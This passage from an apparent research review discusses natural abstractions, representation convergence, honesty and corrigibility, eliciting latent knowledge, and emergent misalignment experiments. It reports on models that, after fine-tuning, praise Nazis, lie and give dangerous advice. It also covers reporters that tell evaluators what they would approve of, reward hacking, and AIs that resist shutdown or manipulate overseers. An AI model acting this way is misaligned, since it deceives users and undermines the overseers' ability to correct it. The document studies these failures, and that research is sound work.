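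The claim about the world is that most physical systems have good summaries, because the information that matters far away from a system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon erases information about where each ball started, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

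According to the hypothesis, a wide variety of learners will find and use roughly the same summaries, and these summaries are the concepts of people's everyday thought and language. The first claim could be true without the second, because two networks could agree on a concept that no person has. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as empirical. To test it, he hoped to build a "thermometer for abstractions", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form.

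Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner's concept must also be available to another. They model concepts as latent variables, which are quantities that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

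$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two sets have in common, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Redundancy means that either set alone is enough to work out Λ, with at most ε bits of uncertainty left.

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is roughly what redundancy requires. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer.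 Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03, so about 6% of possible coins are too close to fair for the second batch to settle the answer, and for those the uncertainty can be up to one bit.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too. Naturalness is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, so for Alice to be certain, her latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her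 latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the conclusion.

Deception fits these conditions less well than the bias of a coin does. Suppose a conversation with a swindler is split into two halves. If each half alone reveals the swindle, redundancy holds, and any learner whose latents explain what the halves have in common must represent the fact that it is a swindle. But a skillful swindle may be detectable only by comparing the halves. The halves also aren't independent given that the speaker is lying, because they share a topic, a language and a tone, so deception could be at most one part of a natural latent.

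More seriously for this question, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's concept to Alice's can be. A scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to anyone who can't feasibly unscramble it. Similarly, a model's concepts might determine whether someone is deceiving the user, but specifying that fact in terms of those concepts might take thousands of bits.

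The result also depends on how the learners divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both near the left end of a line or both near the right end. Their positions share information about which end they are near. But a physicist could also describe the system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them, and those two numbers may share no information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners have already agreed on a division. In physics, location may provide an obvious one, but the natural parts of a promise or an insult are harder to identify.

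*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis more generally. Concepts can depend on the observer. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera has no use for the concept "red", however natural it is for one with a color camera. This is less of a worry for language models because they mostly observe text written by people.

### What different networks agree on

Researchers have also looked for convergence directly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. For a given photograph in a captioned collection, they found the ten other photographs that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If three of the ten captions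 belong to photographs in the first group, the overlap is 30%. They found that this overlap grows as models become more capable.

In 2026, a dispute developed over what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. More dimensions raise unrelated models' scores on global measures, which compare all the items at once. More layers give researchers more pairs to compare, and they usually report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of photographs and captions to see what scores arose by chance. After the correction, the trend toward convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors were.

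You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the global measures also depended on distances, so the comparison mixed up two differences. They linked the items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item, and compared only which items were linked. These trees also became more alike as models grew. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

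But the trees may not add much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees simply connected an item to its nearest neighbor. They also doubt that global convergence has disappeared, and consider it an open question. For one family of language models, the correction for chance turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, but the trend stayed upward when they fixed the layers in advance instead of taking the best match.

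These results support a modest version of the claim about learners, that capable networks increasingly represent the same things as similar. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks' concepts are natural, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and the networks' representations may match because they learned from similar people. Similarity also doesn't determine where a concept's boundary lies. Two models could both represent a white lie as similar to a tactful silence and still differ in whether they classify either as deceptive. Determining whether models represent values similarly requires evidence beyond photographs and captions.

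### Values that are complex, fragile and already in the text

Moral concepts seem less likely to be natural than the rotation of a gear. Kindness probably spread among humans because it helped their ancestors form alliances and raise more children, but other traits, such as a reputation for keeping bargains, could have had the same effects. Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, including how far to adopt another person's goals, how long to stay patient, and which kinds of cheating to watch for. Another species might develop a version that people wouldn't recognize as kindness. If there were 200 such details with eight options each, specifying the human version would take 600 bits, even for a learner that already understood the options.

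Architecture may matter too. People plausibly understand others with the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI whose model of itself has nothing in common with its model of humans might not develop empathy from the same training.

The complexity of human values is how long a description of them would be, and their fragility is how much is lost if that description is slightly wrong. For example, an AI that had learned everything people value except variety might find the best possible afternoon and have everyone relive it forever. Carlsmith describes a worry of this kind behind the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a superintelligence optimizes as hard as it can for values that are slightly off, the result may be worth almost nothing to people.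 Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce motives that are strange as well as slightly off.

Carlsmith shares some of this concern, but he thinks models probably do have the relevant concepts. They first learn from a vast amount of human text, so they have to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers try to shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make people care about inclusive genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had that concept. Carlsmith also cites the human-like concepts that researchers often find inside networks, though he admits that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects.

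A concept can have a long definition and still be easy to learn from examples. Someone describing a face in writing might well forget the nostrils, and a machine that followed the description would draw a grotesque face. A network that learns from photographs draws faces with nostrils, even if it sometimes gets an ear wrong. Learned values might have similarly small errors. How much those errors matter would depend partly on whether people could keep correcting the AI after the first version.

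Both sides could be right, because much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The argument from complexity is about the number of bits needed to define human values, while the argument from human text is about the number needed to point to them in a model that has already learned them. Kindness, for example, could take 600 bits to define and 16 bits to point to.

The rules of chess are an accident of history, and aliens would be very unlikely to invent the same game, but a language model can identify the rules from a single word. So a concept can have a short description for a language model without being a natural abstraction, provided that it comes up often enough in the training text. The hypothesis about constraints therefore requires less than Wentworth's does, but it also gives less reason to expect human concepts in models trained differently. A model that learned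 mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds might understand gears and temperature without having any concept of chess or kindness.

A model's concept of kindness could match people's in every case they have written about and still differ in cases nobody has encountered. Carlsmith thinks the accuracy required depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign AI" for one whose values are so good that people could safely let it run everything, even if it never accepted correction. Carlsmith concedes that current methods are not fit for building one. He would rather aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which can tolerate more errors because it only has to reject dangerous options in the situations it encounters. He compares this to image classifiers, which are useful even though adversarial examples fool them.

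Even this more modest aim faces two problems. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it. He also thinks that if a model's motives are unlike human ones, people will find it harder to predict how those motives apply in new situations. The behavior might then generalize widely but unpredictably.

### Honesty and corrigibility

Developers don't need every constraint to capture all of human values, and some constraints may have much shorter descriptions than others. Honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction) make a useful contrast.

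Honesty is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than, say, modesty. It has a fairly clear core, because a speaker either believes what they assert or doesn't. To predict text well, a model has to distinguish what is true from what each speaker believes, since liars and honestly mistaken people tend to say different things next. Any creatures that signal to one another would also have reason to care whether the signals were true.

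The boundaries of honesty are less clear. "Never assert what you believe is false" is short, but it would let an insurance broker's assistant describe a policy accurately and leave out the clause excluding floods. "Do not deceive the user" covers that omission, but it leaves open how much an honest speaker has to volunteer. People also disagree about whether a guest who praises a bad dinner is deceiving anyone. If convention settles such cases one by one, they make the definition of honesty longer, but a language model that has read a lot about such situations may not need a longer pointer to the concept.

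Carlsmith observes that "corrigibility" sometimes means that a powerful AI is safe despite having imperfect values, and sometimes that an AI lets people shut it down or change its values. These are different properties, since most humans would resist being killed or brainwashed but aren't trying to wipe everyone out.

The best argument that corrigibility is compact is that its definition leaves out the content of human values. An AI that accepts correction doesn't have to know in advance what people want in every situation, because they can tell it later. The description of corrigibility would therefore stay the same length even if human values turned out to be ten times as complicated as anyone thought.

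But the rule also has to cover who may correct the AI, since a thief who steals a copy presumably may not. It should stop the AI from manipulating the people in charge, for example by telling them only things that will make them leave it running. It should also stop the AI from shutting itself down at the first hint of disapproval, which would make it useless. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. For such an AI, corrigibility resembles an exception: "achieve the goal, except by preventing people from stopping you." Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's description of a corrigible AI as one that "somehow fails to kill us" even though it doesn't share our exact values.

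Human writing is also less useful for teaching models corrigibility than honesty. It describes many honest people and liars, but hardly anyone who willingly lets others rewrite their values. Many texts discuss AI that accepts or resists shutdown, but in much of the fiction the machine resists. Obedience may be the nearest familiar concept, but it differs from corrigibility because an obedient assistant would help a rogue employee disable its off switch.

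Honesty therefore seems likely to have the shorter pointer in today's language models, though corrigibility might still have the shorter definition for a learner that starts from nothing. Researchers would have to measure the length of both rules in the same model to know.

### When the nearest concept is the wrong one

Even if a model has an accurate concept of honesty, training may select a similar concept that fits the data better. When people grade an assistant's answers, their grades record what they approve of, which differs from what is true whenever they make a mistake. The rule "say what evaluators approve of" fits both the correct grades and the mistaken ones. As with the rule about the second call center, training can therefore favor it over honesty once the data contain enough predictable mistakes, even if honesty has a shorter description. Collecting more grades of the same quality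 increases the rule's advantage.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives no reason to expect a model to learn truth rather than approval, because approval is a natural concept too. People think and write a great deal about what others will approve of, so a model trained on their text should be able to specify approval with about as short a description as truth.

Better evaluators would make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't grade what they can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the resulting problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks normal. The AI might have the information that the diamond is gone, because it predicted the whole sequence of events,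 but people watching the video would not.

One might therefore train a "reporter", a second system that reads the AI's internal state and answers "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for training, so the training data includes only cases they can judge. Two very different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly. A direct translator reports what the AI's internal state indicates about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

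| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the video shows an empty stand | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and a faked video shows it in place | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the right answer in the first two rows, and people can't supply reliable labels for the third. Since neither reporter makes an error in training, the crossover formula predicts that the model will learn the shorter one, regardless of the number of examples.

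Whether the direct translator is simpler than the simulator depends on how the AI represents the vault. The translator only has to look up where the AI has already worked out the diamond is, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video. If the AI has something like the concept "diamond", the lookup can be short. If it tracks the vault in terms that no human uses, the translator may need a long description of which patterns in those terms amount to a diamond being there. That description could grow as the AI became more sophisticated, while a description of human reasoning would stay about the same length. Christiano and his colleagues therefore worried that a preference for simplicity could favor the simulator.

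Natural latents help only partly. If the presence of the diamond is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that the AI's latents determine it, but the translation could still be very long. The theorem also assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the observations, which isn't true if the AI expects a faked video and the person expects an ordinary one.

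Pre-training on human text should shorten both reporters. It gives the AI a concept of diamonds, which helps the translator, and a detailed understanding of what people believe when they watch videos, which helps the simulator. Similarly, a language model that answers questions about the world has learned both what is true and what people think is true.

The people training the reporter could make the test harder by hiding a scale under the diamond. They could then label some of the faked videos correctly, and a reporter that simulated someone watching only the video would get those wrong. But one that simulated someone with both the video and the scale would still pass. Suppose the translator takes 200 bits, and the simulator takes 100 plus 16 more to specify each new instrument. After seven new instruments, the simulator would take 212 bits and the translator would be shorter. However,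 the simulator could instead use the rule "say what the people labeling the data would conclude from all their instruments", which doesn't get longer when they add another instrument.

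## Broad traits, narrow behaviors and rules with exceptions

People can often describe a narrow behavior as a broad trait plus a condition on when it applies. "Give reckless medical advice", for example, is the trait of giving reckless advice, restricted to medicine. In the imaginary model with 65,536 concepts, labels for the trait and the condition take 16 bits each. If every training example is about medicine, the trait alone fits the examples equally well and takes half as many bits to describe. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the model will often learn the trait without the condition, for the same reason that the hypothesis predicts an honest assistant won't learn the insurance exception.

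Experiments on emergent misalignment come close to testing this, but none of those described here measured the length of either rule. The prediction also depends on how a model stores the narrow behavior. A model trained on a lot of text about quackery may have a single label for it, in which case dropping the condition that limits the behavior to medicine would not shorten the rule.

### The original finding and its control

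In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misbehavior was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. The model clearly hadn't kept to the condition "when writing code", but if it had dropped the condition altogether, it should have misbehaved far more often.

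Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. Description length accounts for this quite well. A model that already follows instructions needs almost no additional bits for "do what the user asks", and that rule explains every one of the modified examples. It doesn't explain the original examples, where nobody asked for flaws. Betley and colleagues explained the result similarly, saying that the assistant's behavior in the modified examples makes sense without assuming malicious intentions.

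Later results suggest that the course-material control, which seems reliable for GPT-4o, is less reliable for other models. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the course-material version behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the training requests. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%. In Nadaf's runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the contrast was reversed, and the course-material version led to more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than ordinary insecure code did (1.8 to 5.2%).

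### Reusing a concept the model already has

Dropping the condition leaves a short rule only if the model already has a concept for the broad trait. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a concept inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

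One feature was named the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. A persona here is a consistent pattern of behavior across tasks that people can describe briefly. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

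The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, so identifying one takes about 21 bits. This is a real counterpart to the imaginary model's 16-bit labels, but one feature doesn't describe the whole result. Several features for sarcasm also had strong effects. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. Naming the ten most influential features would take about 210 bits, plus more to specify how strongly each should apply.

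Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A written demonstration can carry a lot of information about the kind of character who would write it, while a reward is just a number. They concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is close to saying that general misalignment has a short description. But the hypothesis needs that description to be shorter than the description of "give wrong answers about health", and this doesn't follow from their conclusion.

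Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on a concept already present in the model. The Qwen model processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because only the description changed, it accounted for any difference in activations. Nadaf used these differences to extract a "persona subspace", a small set of directions in the activations, for each of four domains, including code and sports. The four subspaces overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would.

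Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this subspace from its activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the concept existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning made use of it. However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This would happen if the narrow rule were the broad trait plus a condition, since the rule can't exist without the trait, but also if the intervention left the model unable to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf couldn't tell whether the fine-tuned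 model had other ways to produce the rest or whether removal is a weaker intervention at that stage.

The picture of a trait plus a condition also implies that misalignment should be broader when bad advice covers four domains instead of one. The condition then has to name all four domains, which takes 64 bits instead of 16, so dropping it saves more. Nadaf held the amount of bad data constant and spread it over either one domain or four. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, showed a small extra effect from training on the four domains together. That effect changed sign when the measure also included aligned answers, so the results are weak support for the prediction at best.

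Changing what a model associates with a character also changes how it generalizes. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how training on documents can link behaviors to the same character, so that later fine-tuning on one behavior brings out another. It also cites a model that, after fine-tuning on outdated bird names, began to act in other ways as if it belonged to the nineteenth century. These results fit a measure of description length that depends on the learner, because the documents change which traits the model can specify briefly.

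Generalization also depends on the stage of pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the direction changed repeatedly during pre-training. It conjectures that the representations behind this kind of generalization suddenly break and recover. If so, the description length of the broad trait should change abruptly when they do.

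### Misalignment that fades with distance

Emergent misalignment is stronger on some prompts than on others, although a rule without a condition should apply everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in a model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the researchers had simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this sort, which is evidence against the view that fine-tuning just switches on a general evil persona.

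The format of the training data also mattered. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues also found that the activation direction associated with misalignment in models trained on medical advice was similar to the one in models trained on financial advice, but almost unrelated to the one in models trained on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are hard to explain if every dataset activates a single pointer to "bad". They also seem to conflict with Nadaf's finding that code shares a subspace with the other domains, although Nadaf derived that subspace from descriptions of speakers in an original model, not from the behavior of fine-tuned models.

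Distance is a better predictor of where misalignment will appear than the hypothesis is, at least in its simple form, where a condition is either present or absent. But distance alone doesn't explain why flawed code leads to praise for dictators rather than, say, careless answers about history. Explaining that still seems to require a concept that connects flawed code to praise for dictators.

Fine-tuning changes more than which persona the model adopts. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 different characters and answer a questionnaire on morality. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Insecure code also made repeated answers by the same character less consistent in all four model families they tested, though much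 of this happened with secure code too. If insecure code had only switched the model's default persona from "helpful assistant" to "villain", its portrayals of other characters should not have changed.

### The line that narrow and broad rates share

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, a setting that might have let a model learn the narrow behavior without the broad trait. Misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a model that fit the training data equally well with meaningfully less misalignment. This agrees with the earlier result that the narrow solution exists but is less stable and less efficient than the general one.

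Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in other domains, such as home repair. The narrow and broad rates follow a curve when plotted as percentages, but fall roughly on a straight line after a probit transform.

The probit transform converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of a bell curve lies below the middle, so 50% becomes 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so 84% becomes 1, and 98% becomes about 2. In the other direction, 16% becomes −1. The transform, written Φ⁻¹, stretches the two ends of the scale, where a few percentage points can represent a large change in behavior. The line is

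$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{elsewhere}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where the slope β is how fast the trait spreads to the other domain as it strengthens in the training domain. The following figures are invented, with α set to −0.5.

| Rate in the training domain | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
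| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 98% | 86% | 62% |

A lower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the behavior well. In the first row, a lower slope goes with a higher rate elsewhere.

For each pair of domains, models from different families and of different sizes fell on roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line from four models to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, including one model with a slope of 0.16 for a pair of domains where the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

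Most training settings changed where a model fell on the line but had little effect on the line's slope. Many of the runs used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small update whose size depends on a number called the rank. For the Qwen model they examined most closely, changing the rank, training all the parameters instead, and changing the weight decay each changed the slope by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model. It made hardly any difference to sycophancy, which appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain regardless of which layers they trained.

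A description-length account probably wouldn't have predicted much of this. Lowering the LoRA rank might produce more spread if it limited the update tightly enough to favor the shorter rule, but even a rank of one leaves ample room for a 16-bit condition. For a single matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, it allows 10,240 adjustable numbers, or about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each. The stable slope is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't support it.

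The effect of the later layers is harder to explain by description length, because the lengths of "unsafe" and "unsafe about medicine" don't involve layers. One could say that the last three layers form a different learner, for which the broad trait has a longer description, but until someone measures whether it does, this is an explanation after the fact. It's also unclear why flattery should spread more than unsafe advice, since "only in medicine" should add the same number of bits to either description.

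### Does the broad trait last?

According to the persistence claim, a compact rule should survive further training better than a longer one. Emergent misalignment doesn't seem very persistent. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misalignment to 0.1%, and training on 120 correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. The claim could still hold, because "be the usual assistant" may be an even shorter rule for a model with so much previous training in that role.

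Some of these quick recoveries may have another cause. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. Perhaps the model had partly learned to write long answers, which is also a short rule. Wang and colleagues used different data and a different model, so their result may not have this problem, but it is worth checking.

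Further training can also make the trait conditional again without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the standard questions. When a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) required answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The rate is still low, but the pattern resembles a rule with an exception, "be helpful, except when the task looks like code".

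### What exceptions cost

The cost of an exception depends on whether the model has a concept that covers it. Suppose a rule gives the right verdict on 990 of 1,000 cases and the wrong one on 10 that have nothing in common. There are C(1000, 10) ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000, or about 2.6 × 10²³, so listing the exceptions takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{10} \approx 78 \text{ bits}.$$

If the 10 exceptions are exactly the cases about insurance, a single 16-bit label covers them. Listing the exceptions is shorter when there is only one, at about 10 bits, but listing two takes about 19, so the label is shorter for two or more.

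The two descriptions also lead to different behavior in new cases. An assistant that had memorized a list of 10 past conversations as exceptions would still follow the plain rule in every new conversation, while one that had learned an exception for insurance would apply it to every future conversation about insurance. Exceptions that can be described briefly in the model's concepts might therefore be a greater risk for developers than arbitrary ones, even though arbitrary exceptions make the rule longer.

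Experiments that mix good and bad training data fit this distinction. Dubiński and colleagues created 6,000 recipes and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which the fish recipes, 10 to 30% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. The rule "be harmful" would be wrong for most of these recipes, so limiting it to fish shortens the description of the data by much more than the 16 bits needed to state the condition. The models kept the condition and gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The harmful behavior had therefore broadened from poisonous recipes to bad advice, and its condition from fish to topics related to the sea.

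Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time with the system prompt that resembled code. Wang and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with secure code, so no obvious feature of a request predicted which kind of answer would follow. With 75% insecure code, the model became mildly misaligned on general questions. The two teams graded answers differently, which makes the numbers hard to compare. Still, the misalignment was mostly confined to code-like prompts when one familiar concept, code, separated the good examples from the bad. This could also have a simpler explanation, since only Dubiński and colleagues' mixture directly trained the model to behave well in conversation.

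### The Tolerance Principle

Linguists have a theory of how many exceptions a rule can survive. English-speaking children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense despite "went", "sang" and many others. Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, from 2016, predicts that a learner will adopt a rule covering N items only if the number of exceptions is at most

$$\theta_N = \frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

A rule covering 100 verbs can have at most about 22 exceptions, and a rule covering 1,000 can have at most about 145. With more exceptions than that, the learner is expected to memorize each verb instead of forming a general rule.

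Yang derived the limit from the time it takes to produce a word. A speaker who has a rule must search the whole list of exceptions before applying the rule to a regular word. A speaker without a rule searches a list of all N words, with the common ones first. If word frequencies follow the usual pattern, in which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, this search takes about N/ln N steps on average. The rule saves time only if the list of exceptions is shorter than that.

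Counting bits gives a different limit on exceptions. Suppose a rule for yes-or-no verdicts takes 48 bits to state. Recording 100 verdicts individually takes 100 bits, and the rule plus a list of its exceptions takes fewer only if there are at most 12 exceptions. With 1,000 verdicts, the rule saves bits even with more than 300 exceptions, because its 48 bits are a small part of the total. So as the number of cases grows, a learner that minimizes bits can tolerate a larger share of exceptions, while the tolerable share shrinks for a learner that minimizes time.

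Experiments with infants fit Yang's formula well. For 16 sentences the limit is 5.77 exceptions, and in a 2023 experiment by Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond, 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested the same kind of rule on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much text as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on invented words, varying the number of sentences and the share of exceptions. In a second experiment, the rule was that a string of 16 binary digits should begin with 1.

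Neither experiment showed a significant drop in accuracy at Yang's limit. Accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, and it often stayed high even when their number was well above the limit. Going through the same sentences ten times instead of four also helped, although repetition plays no role in the theory. The simpler rule took hundreds of examples to learn and the word-order rule took thousands, as one would expect if longer rules need more data.

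These models had no earlier training, so the result can't show how exceptions affect a rule that a model can already represent using concepts it has learned. The tests measured only how strongly a model preferred the rule in new cases, not whether it had memorized the exceptions. If fine-tuned models behave similarly, though, even a small number of exceptions would weaken a constraint somewhat.

### When conditions hold and when they leak

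Developers sometimes want a behavior to appear only under a certain condition. A company might want its assistant to bluff in a poker game and nowhere else. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot then brought up goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

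To find out when this happens, they trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviors under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviors included mentioning goblins, flattering the user and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task. They compared how often each model showed the behavior under its training prompt and under other prompts. Before training, they had measured how much each prompt changed the model's activations relative to the default prompt. The larger the change, the more the behavior stayed confined to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other. A behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely.

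Training under a "playful mentor" prompt made goblins 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than elsewhere. A simple version of the hypothesis does not predict this result. The training sets contained no examples under other prompts, so dropping the condition should shorten the description whichever prompt it names, and every behavior should spread to other prompts. Gradient descent may instead attach a behavior to whatever is most active during training, which could be the prompt if it is distinctive. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. The behavior depended on activations at the system prompt in models where it stayed confined to that prompt, and on activations at the marker that opens every reply in a model where it spread.

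Including examples of ordinary behavior limited the trained behavior to the intended prompt much more reliably. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Adding the original model's own answers under the default prompt to the training data changed the rates to 62.7% and 4.0%. The added examples contradict the rule "always mention goblins" but not the rule "mention goblins under any prompt except the default". The second rule seems about as short as the condition the developers intended, but the model mostly didn't learn it.

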